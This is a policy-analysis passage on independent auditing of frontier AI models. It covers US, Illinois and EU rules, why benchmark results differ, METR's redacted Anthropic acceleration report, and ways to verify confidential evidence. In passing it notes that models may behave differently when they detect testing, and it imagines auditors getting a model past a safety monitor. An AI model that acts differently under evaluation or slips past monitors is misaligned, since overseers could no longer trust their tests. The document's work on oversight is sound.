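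The second exception is sensible because capable evaluators are so scarce that, without it, a fairly safe model could be kept off the market for months. But the developer sets the terms of the job. If it offers three days of access and a strict confidentiality agreement, good evaluators may well decline, and the developer can then report that nobody suitable came forward. The AI Office would need to look at what the developer offered, as well as how long it advertised.

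The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't itself require an outside evaluator, so a developer that doesn't use one hasn't necessarily broken the law, but it has given up the easiest way to show that its evaluation was adequate.

### The bills in Congress

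The most detailed plan is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as Illinois. Large developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization" (IVO) within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. The director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and could revoke their licences.

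To get a licence, an organisation would have to show it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. Once hired, the auditor could ask for unredacted records, access to systems and conversations with staff. The developer could impose security and confidentiality rules only if it tailored them narrowly to protect its secrets, and the auditor's report would have to describe any material limit. OpenAI's rule that Apollo Research may speak freely only with approved employees would be hard to defend under this standard.

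Under the draft, an auditor who learned that a model had gained a new ability and that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid would have to tell the government within seven days. The developer would then have seven days to respond, and its response would have to include the auditor's signed opinion on whether the planned fix was adequate. The director could also order an extra audit to reproduce an earlier finding, which neither the accord nor the EU Code provides for.

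Unlike the Illinois auditor, an IVO would judge whether the developer's framework is good enough as well as whether the developer follows it. Developers would therefore gain much less by promising little. However, the draft uses a strange test of "good enough", under which mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both.

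Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 10% chance of causing a cyberattack that costs $5 billion. The benefits easily outweigh the expected loss of $500 million, so on a plain reading the developer passes, even if it skipped a cheap filter that would have removed most of the risk. Two auditors could also disagree by a factor of ten about the benefits before either had tested anything. Under a requirement to reduce risks wherever the cost is reasonable, the developer would have to add the filter, and the auditors would have less room to disagree.

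Another clause may hinder enforcement. The center would refer problems that audits uncover to the attorney general, but the draft bars any government from regulating an activity by using information that companies gave the center about it. A developer's lawyers could argue that this covers audit reports. The drafters presumably didn't intend that, and a sentence exempting audit reports would fix the problem.

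The public would get little detail about any one company, because the reports would go to the government, which would publish only periodic summaries of the combined findings. State attorneys general could request the reports. Developers that break the draft's transparency rules would face fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. Those rules and the section that sets up the center would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. That leaves time for about five rounds of audits, enough to learn from but perhaps too few to persuade anyone to build a large auditing firm. The draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws on model development, so passing the draft could affect the Illinois audits.

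Neither this draft nor a similar Senate bill, which would mandate safety reviews, has become law. Opponents blocked the Senate bill on 29 September, the day Trump and the companies signed the accord. Duball reported the next day that Congress remained at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had made an earlier House task force's recommendations obsolete.

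| Instrument | Binding or voluntary | Trigger | Who evaluates | Against what standard | What is published | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Signature; auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | An "independent external auditor or evaluator", undefined | What the company intends its controls to do | No public report specified; findings go to a board committee | None |
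| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue; annual from 2028 | Independent third party that the developer hires | The developer's own framework | Framework and model reports, with further rules for audit results | Follows the template of California and New York, which both fine violators |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, as a way to comply with a binding Act | Model with systemic risk, unless an exception applies | Qualified independent evaluators | The Code's rules for evaluation and the developer's own risk criteria | Summaries where needed; fuller reports go to the AI Office | Fines for breaches of the Act |
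| House draft | Would be binding | Same thresholds as Illinois; every six months | Federally licensed organisation that the developer hires | The developer's framework, and whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Framework and model reports; combined audit findings | Fines of up to $1 million a day per violation of the transparency rules |

### Would anyone be able to compare the audits?

Desai argues that without a definition of a qualified, independent assessor, two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but her argument is strong when applied to the accord.

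Suppose one signatory hires an accounting firm, which confirms from the records that the monitoring software ran every day. Another hires a team of AI researchers, who spend three months trying to get a model past the monitor and succeed four times. Both companies have kept their promise, but the second company's report looks worse even though its monitoring may well be better. Anyone comparing the reports would probably draw the wrong conclusion, and the second company might hire accountants the next year to avoid another embarrassing report.

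Defenders of the accord can reply that standards usually grow out of practice. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start", and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. There is also a good technical reason for patience, since a law that prescribed particular tests in 2026 might force auditors to keep running them long after every model could pass. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it still is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and how little agreement there is about the main risks.

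Independent evaluation is also developing without a legal requirement. Desai cites a new joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the AI standards company AIUC, which combines an established type of examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

The reply is persuasive about test methods but much less so about independence. It doesn't take years of experiments to decide whether an auditor may own shares in the company it audits or assess controls it helped to design. Other professions settled such questions long ago, and the signatories could adopt their answers. Two American states have begun to address the related question of who may audit, California with a planned registry of auditors and Virginia with a study of licensing.

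Practice also produces good standards only if people can learn from it. If six auditors each report confidentially to a different company's board committee, the companies can discuss the findings when they meet, but rival auditors, researchers and legislators can't, so the resulting standards would be the developers' own.

The signatories could fix much of this without agreeing on a single test. Each could publish its auditor's name and fee, what the auditor examined and against what criteria, what access the signatory refused, and when the work finished. Readers could then see that the accountants had checked records while the researchers had attacked the monitor, and wouldn't mistake the clean report for the better result. The House draft already requires auditors to report most of these details to the government.

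## Why can two evaluations of the same model disagree?

Publishing what each auditor did would make audits easier to compare, but it wouldn't make the auditors agree. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got two different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, though nobody had made a mistake in either evaluation. It scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

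A result is repeatable if the same team can get it again with the same setup, reproducible if another team can get it with that setup, and replicable if another team can get it with its own setup. Replicability is the strictest of the three and matters most for assurance, because a criminal who misuses a model will use their own software and prompts. A finding that holds only with one evaluator's software is therefore a poor guide to the danger.

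### Chance and the choice of tasks

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Evaluators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but some variation remains even at zero, partly because of how providers process requests in batches. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns about this remaining variation. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union.

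Members of this network measured the effect in a joint test of AI agents, in which two models each had ten attempts at 79 hacking exercises (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). One model solved 57% of the exercises on some attempts but not others, and the other model had similarly mixed results on 49%. A single attempt at each exercise would therefore have given a rather arbitrary list of which ones each model could solve. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

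The choice of tasks adds uncertainty that extra attempts at the same tasks can't remove. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 hacking tasks, and the model completes 24 of them, or 12%. The developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model with a true success rate of 15% or more. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such a result, is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or 2.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors from the result, from 7.5% to 16.5%. Because this range includes 15%, the evaluator can't tell whether the model reaches the threshold.

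A second evaluator using 200 different tasks of the same kind could easily get 17%. The two results would fall on opposite sides of the threshold, although chance alone could explain the difference.

This calculation treats the tasks as independent, which they often aren't. Five tasks might all involve breaking into the same kind of web server, and a model that can exploit the server's weaknesses will probably do well on all five. Suppose the 200 tasks form 40 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group. The variance is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, so the 200 tasks provide only as much information as about 67 independent ones. The standard error rises to 4 points and the interval widens to about 4% to 20%.

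The evaluator would need about 450 independent tasks, or 1,350 tasks in groups like these, to distinguish 12% from 15% with this much confidence. Cybench, one of the two hacking tests that Seah and colleagues used, has 40 tasks.

It would be safer to require the whole interval to fall below the threshold than to let a developer with an undecided result proceed on the best estimate of 12%. Some harmless models would then get safeguards they don't need, but developers would have a good reason to pay for bigger tests.

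Evaluators also need to say which kind of accuracy their error bars describe. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Running the same 200 tasks a thousand times would measure accuracy on those tasks almost perfectly, but the evaluator would still have only 200 tasks for estimating accuracy on the wider population. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes an analysis of 22 models in which some pairs could differ clearly on a fixed test but not on the wider population. Safety claims nearly always concern the wider population, because attackers don't restrict themselves to the evaluator's questions.

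### Prompts, tools and effort

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapted one.

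The harness also changed how much reasoning effort appeared to matter. In the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% when it reasoned briefly to 62.7% when it reasoned as long as possible. In the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort level, including with no reasoning. Two evaluators using different harnesses could therefore disagree about whether longer reasoning makes the model much better.

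OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history got too long, so the model had to keep working out the game again. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation is convincing, and it uses the same settings in its own products.

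ARC Prize also has a good reason for keeping the standard harness, since a common, minimal interface allows a fair comparison between models from different companies. It now publishes both scores with clear labels. For a safety evaluation, the adapted score is usually more important, because a capable attacker would use whatever setup works best. However, the labels can be left out when scores are quoted. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing the era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% score.

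Two evaluations of the same model can disagree because the evaluators differ in elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean government institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same reading-comprehension test. They followed the same broad strategy but wrote different prompts. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the model scored 73.3 in the British evaluation, 77.5 in the Singaporean and 82.7 in the American. The Americans had spent extra time on their prompts and asked the model to reason step by step. The British and American error bars, only ±0.4 and ±0.3, covered chance but not the evaluators' choices, which affected the scores far more.

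Giving a model more resources doesn't always improve its results. In the test of AI agents, doubling the amount of text a model could read and write produced almost no extra successes. Removing the tool for running Python code also made little difference, because the models found other ways to run it. Seah and colleagues caution that more capable models might make better use of a higher text limit. They suggest that, before the main test, evaluators find the point where extra resources stop helping.

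An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the model does well on a set of questions will get an inflated score on those questions. The Network's guidance suggests tuning on 70–80% of the questions and keeping 20–30% for the final result. This is sensible, but having fewer questions makes the final result less precise. An evaluator with 200 questions might have 50 left for the final test, and a 12% success rate on 50 independent questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 21%.

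### Which version did they test?

Before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested how seven chatbots answered questions about voting. NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). In October, 14% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, compared with one in three for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version.

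They could settle this by asking both versions the same questions on the same day and publishing all the answers. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta and Google made a similar argument about an earlier test, and that Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach the chatbot first. Developer interfaces are worth testing because many companies build products on them, but an evaluator who tests only the developer interface shouldn't present the result as what ordinary voters see.

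Results can also differ because of configuration drift, in which a system changes while its name stays the same. A company that hosts someone else's model may, for example, compress it to save money, which can make it less capable. An evaluator who gets a lower score in March than a rival got in January may have tested a different system. The Network advises evaluators to run a few questions first and investigate if the results differ much from published ones. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

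Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so results from an artificial-looking test may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Unreliable graders and faulty questions

Two evaluations of the same model can disagree because their graders, whether people or AI models, differ on what counts as a success. In the joint agent test, people and two AI models graded how other models handled tasks involving fraud and private data. The better AI grader disagreed with the human graders in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the worse one in 23–41%. They often disagreed about agents that began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The human graders failed these agents for partly complying, while some AI graders passed them because they hadn't finished the task. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the human graders, but in Mandarin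 both were stricter.

A grader that misjudges successes and failures at the same rate can still bias the result. Suppose it gets 15% of each wrong. A model that completes 12% of its tasks will appear to complete about 23%, because there are many more failures to misread as successes than the reverse. A low rate of dangerous behaviour is therefore especially hard to measure with a mediocre grader.

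People can also agree about every answer and still report different totals. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, tested chatbots' answers to election questions in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). It found that 29% of responses to generic English questions were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of those were only incomplete or unclear, and ISD judged that 12% of all responses could seriously mislead a voter. A headline writer could fairly use either 29% or 12%, depending on whether they counted every flawed response or only the seriously misleading ones.

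Sometimes the test itself is wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems that software engineers had checked, and for more than a year it was a standard measure of AI coding. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create it, withdrew its support in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Engineers had re-examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models couldn't reliably solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The automatic check for one problem rejected any solution that lacked a function called "get_annotation", which the problem never mentioned.

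About 16% of the test's problems are flawed even if the other 362 are perfect. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research group that runs the test independently, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% flawed. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed". Its own scores also rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its testing software, so an evaluator's results can differ even from its own earlier ones.

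OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. The test's problems come from public software projects, which AI developers also use as training material. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of a problem and its solution when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible, and in at least one of them its reasoning drew on notes about a later version of the software.

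Faulty questions lower a model's score and leaked answers raise it. A test with both problems can produce a plausible but wrong score, and it is hard to tell how much each problem contributed to the error.

Broken test environments cause similar problems. In the agent test, Seah and colleagues found signs of faults such as missing files in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A stronger model could have worked around these faults, but an evaluator who counted every failure as a lack of hacking ability would probably have underestimated both models.

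### What evaluators should record

A replicability standard would require evaluators to record enough for another team to repeat the test or work out why its own results differ.

| Record | What another team needs to know |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, provider and test dates; which interface and safeguards were on |
| Settings | Randomness, reasoning effort, length limits, and what the harness keeps or discards |
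| Code | The exact testing software, prompts and tools |
| Task sample | How the evaluator chose the tasks, which ones are related, and which it dropped |
| Elicitation budget | Staff time, computing and attempts per task; settings tried and abandoned |
| Grader accuracy | Wrong passes and wrong failures, measured against people on a sample |
| Failed runs | Crashes, refusals and broken environments, and how the evaluator counted them |
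| Uncertainty | An interval that allows for related tasks, and the population it describes |

Software can capture the first three records automatically at little cost. Checking a grader or writing hundreds of new tasks is expensive and takes skilled people. The Network does not say which of these a small evaluator should do first if it can't afford them all.

Existing guidance covers much of this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on how to choose and run automated tests, and how to analyse and report the results. The Network's July guidance builds on that draft and recommends that evaluators keep the model version, provider, code, settings and full logs. It also recommends deciding on the experiments before testing starts, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient result later.

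But the Network's guidance doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, or tests of how models tend to behave. These are among the most important evaluations for catastrophic risk. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), UK AISI promises more work on agents.

STREAM, a proposed reporting standard, focuses on what developers should disclose in the reports they publish with new models, starting with tests of knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Reed (2025) and two co-authors used it to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. STREAM helps readers see whether an evaluator ran a sound test, whereas NIST and the Network mostly help evaluators run one. A full standard needs to do both, and none of the three is compulsory.

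Full logs are worth keeping even when the evaluators are careful. Seah and colleagues' detailed results show that more randomness hurt the model they call Model E and barely affected Model F, but their list of key findings swaps the two models. This mistake is easy to make, and anyone with the logs could correct it.

### Testing the evaluators

Laboratories in other fields have a simple way to find out whether their results can be trusted. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends samples of the same material, such as water containing a known amount of lead, to many laboratories. Each laboratory measures its sample and receives a score:

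z = (result − reference value) / standard deviation

The reference value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer, and the standard deviation sets how much variation is acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score below −3 or above 3 calls for action. Laboratories accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 use such tests to monitor their work.

American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama in the first joint AI test by government institutes. On a set of school mathematics problems, the Americans scored the model at 96.4%, the British at 94.8% and the Singaporeans at 89.9%. The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how their software read the answers and how long it let the model reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

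Suppose the organiser of a proficiency test had set a reference value of 96 and a standard deviation of 2. Singapore's first result would have scored about −3, enough to trigger an investigation even if the three teams had never met. Its corrected result would have scored 0.1.

The reading-comprehension results are a harder case, because nobody's software was broken. If the organiser kept the same standard deviation but used the average of the three scores as the reference value, the Americans would score about 2.4 and the British −2.3. Both would look questionable, even though the Americans had just done more to bring out the model's ability. When the ability is dangerous, comparing evaluators with the average favours those who make the same half-hearted effort as everyone else. A better reference value would be the best performance that one team achieved and another reproduced. An organiser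 could also train a model to have a known weakness and see which evaluators find it.

Later joint exercises were larger but less like proficiency tests. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third was the agent test. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks and translated material for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. This work was useful, but it doesn't show whether the institute's staff could have replicated the results.

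Wider participation helped evaluators interpret results. One model seemed safer with sensitive information in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team, which included native speakers, concluded that the model often used Farsi tools too poorly to complete harmful tasks. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

### Should test questions stay secret?

When a test's questions are published, anyone can replicate the test or discover that some of the questions are broken. But published questions end up in training data, and questions about weapons or hacking may also help attackers. Canada's AI safety institute therefore favours openness with exceptions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators document their purpose, metrics, datasets and methods. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian institute would withhold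 dangerous datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards.

Some organisations already keep their questions hidden. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize reports record scores only on unpublished tasks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST launched a programme in July 2026 to test models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

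Hidden questions can still leak. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, so it needs an enforceable promise that the developer won't keep them or train on them. Secrecy also makes bad questions harder to catch. For an earlier version of its test, ARC Prize tried every task on members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved. That works for puzzles, but few people are qualified to check a test of advanced virology, and some of them may work for the developers.

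A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and a few sample questions, and let a second evaluator inspect and run the hidden set. Another team could write new questions to the same specification. If a model does much better on the old questions than on the new ones, and people find both sets equally hard, the old questions have probably leaked. Secret questions are therefore easier to deal with than a developer's secret records, which outsiders cannot recreate.

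The organiser could publish the old questions after replacing them, so that everyone could look for faults. But the second evaluator should still inspect the questions before anyone relies on the results, because publication doesn't guarantee a prompt check. SWE-bench Verified was public from the start, yet OpenAI's audit came 18 months after its release.

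## How can a finding be checked when its evidence is confidential?

A second evaluator can check hidden test questions by writing new ones, but nobody outside a developer can recreate its internal records. On 5 November 2026, METR published a finding, based heavily on such records, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If METR is right, governments may have less time than they assumed to prepare for more capable systems. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

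### What METR measured

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, about eleven weeks, at roughly the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a news site's summary, reports that they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. As usual, METR took no payment beyond free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. It therefore relied on Anthropic for their benchmark scores.

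The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, it got results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year afterwards, which gives a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and 13 points a year is more typical, using that rate as the baseline lowers the ratio to about 1.5.

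METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR's overall conclusion, "around twice the rate" on well-specified tasks, also draws on evidence that readers can't see. The team wasn't unanimous, and METR wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. A reader who has only the benchmark analysis can fairly conclude that Anthropic has sped up, but not whether by a factor of 1.1 or 2.9, and a government would plan very differently for each.

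Tests of public models don't settle whether AI progress has lastingly sped up either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence from models that other teams can also test. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain, and only Anthropic can supply those scores.

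### What Anthropic removed

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. What it couldn't discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottlenecks matter because they affect whether progress will keep getting faster. Mowshowitz infers from the report that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

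METR wrote that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they cover. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations". Another competent team could therefore reach a different conclusion from the same documents. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

METR's independence matters more because readers don't have the data. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

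Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment. Under the arrangement it announced on 15 October, it can redact only predefined categories of information. The assessment began two months before that announcement, so we can learn little from it about how Anthropic will use the narrower right. However, a category for commercially sensitive training details could still cover much of what Anthropic removed in November.

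### What an outsider found in the private version

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its own models. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. An ordinary reader would probably have concluded that the speedup was well below twofold.

Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate the value implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

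The public statement was true, at least as a report of what Anthropic believed, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold, which nobody outside the company could have known. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this almost three months after the original claim.

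An earlier review shows that access can also expose plain mistakes. METR (2026) examined the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's model. Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR found the evidence in the report inadequate and said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion of very low risk on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

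### Is the secrecy justified?

Anthropic's reasons for the redactions include commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up its rivals. The second is also a safety argument. If AI really has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, a detailed account of how it did so could help other developers do the same, including those with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry in September to slow down, and publishing such an account would work against that. A company that couldn't redact anything might also refuse to let evaluators in. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them.

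Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and technology, tested this argument almost immediately. On 27 November he asked Anthropic for METR's full report or an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December and gave one general reason for all the redactions, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

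Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that this did not justify withholding them from a committee that would read them in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

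Byrne has the stronger argument. The danger of helping rivals is a strong reason not to publish training methods, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a few people who have promised not to disclose them. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and most members of parliament would need help to interpret the material. Anthropic could deal with much of this by letting the committee read the report on its premises, with METR's staff there to explain it.

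Another reason to want a second reader is that the public can't rule out that Anthropic chose its redactions to influence investors or regulators, though nothing suggests it did. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Investors might welcome evidence of rapid improvement, while regulators might be alarmed by it.

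### Letting a few more people look

A confidential finding is easier to check if the evaluator and the developer agree at the start who else may see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiers of access, in which the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The developer could show the most sensitive material to only a few of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If even that were too risky, an AI system could analyse or summarise the material for the auditors.

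In METR's case, the public might get the estimate of 1.9, a regulator might also get the intermediate measures, and a few people might read the training details on site. Under this tiered access, the public knows that someone whose interests differ from the developer's has seen the evidence, but still has to trust those readers to understand it and to object if the published version misleads.

A sealed evidence file would give such readers something definite to examine. At the end of an assessment, the evaluator would copy every document, data set and interview note it relied on, and index each item to the conclusion it supports. It would then lock the file away, perhaps on the developer's premises, under terms that name an overseer and specify when the overseer may open it, which might be after a serious incident or a formal complaint. The overseer could then check whether the evidence exists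 and supports what the evaluator wrote, but couldn't use the file to find evidence that the developer never handed over. The parties also need to agree on the overseer before the work starts, because a developer has little reason to accept one after an embarrassing finding.

Re-performance goes further: a second evaluator repeats the analysis from the same file without knowing the first evaluator's answer, then publishes its own estimate. If another team had also estimated Anthropic's acceleration at about 2, readers could trust METR's figure more, whereas an estimate of 1.3 would have shown that much depended on METR's judgment. Publishing either number would give a rival almost nothing to copy, so the developers' main argument for secrecy barely applies. The House draft would let a federal director order such a repeat.

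But two evaluators who work from the same incomplete records can make the same mistake, so the second team should also do some of its own interviews and ask for records that the first team didn't request. The second team would need much less than eleven weeks if the first had indexed its evidence well.

### A public log of redactions

Readers can judge a redacted report better if they know what is missing. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions in an online comment. They covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions.

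A fuller log would give each redaction its own entry. An entry might read: "Four paragraphs and a chart with estimates of algorithmic progress were removed because they could help competitors. The conclusion on acceleration depends on them. This redaction will be reviewed in November 2027." METR's table of missing evidence already does part of this. Adding expiry dates would be useful, because many training secrets probably lose their value within a year or two as rivals catch up.

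Readers can see from a log how much they are missing, but they have to take its descriptions on trust. They also can't tell whether the reason given for a redaction is good, so someone who has seen the original needs to judge that. For a 2025 review of another Anthropic risk report, METR read both the redacted and the unredacted drafts and published a synopsis of the redactions. In its updated review of the February 2026 report, however, METR didn't consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

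### Fixing the evidence in place

Cryptography offers an easy way to detect later changes to a confidential file. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which for the widely used SHA-256 can be written in 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. METR could hash its evidence file on the day it finished and print the 64 characters in the public report. If Anthropic released the file in 2029, anyone could hash it and compare the result with the printed one.

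A plain hash can give away a short secret, however. Suppose the redacted item is a single figure between 1.00 and 5.00. To two decimal places there are only 401 possibilities, and a laptop could hash all of them in under a second and see which one matched. METR would therefore combine the message *m* with a long random number *r* and publish the commitment

c = SHA-256(r, m)

METR would later reveal *r* and *m* together. If *r* is 256 bits long, nobody can guess it. METR could also commit to each document separately, so that Anthropic could release a harmless chart without revealing the rest.

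A commitment proves that the file existed when METR published the hash and that nobody has altered it since. If Anthropic had published a hash of its private August report, readers could eventually have confirmed that METR was quoting the version Anthropic held at the time. A commitment doesn't show that the contents are true or complete. Someone also has to keep the file, and only a contract or a law can force anyone to disclose it.

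### Proving which model gave an answer

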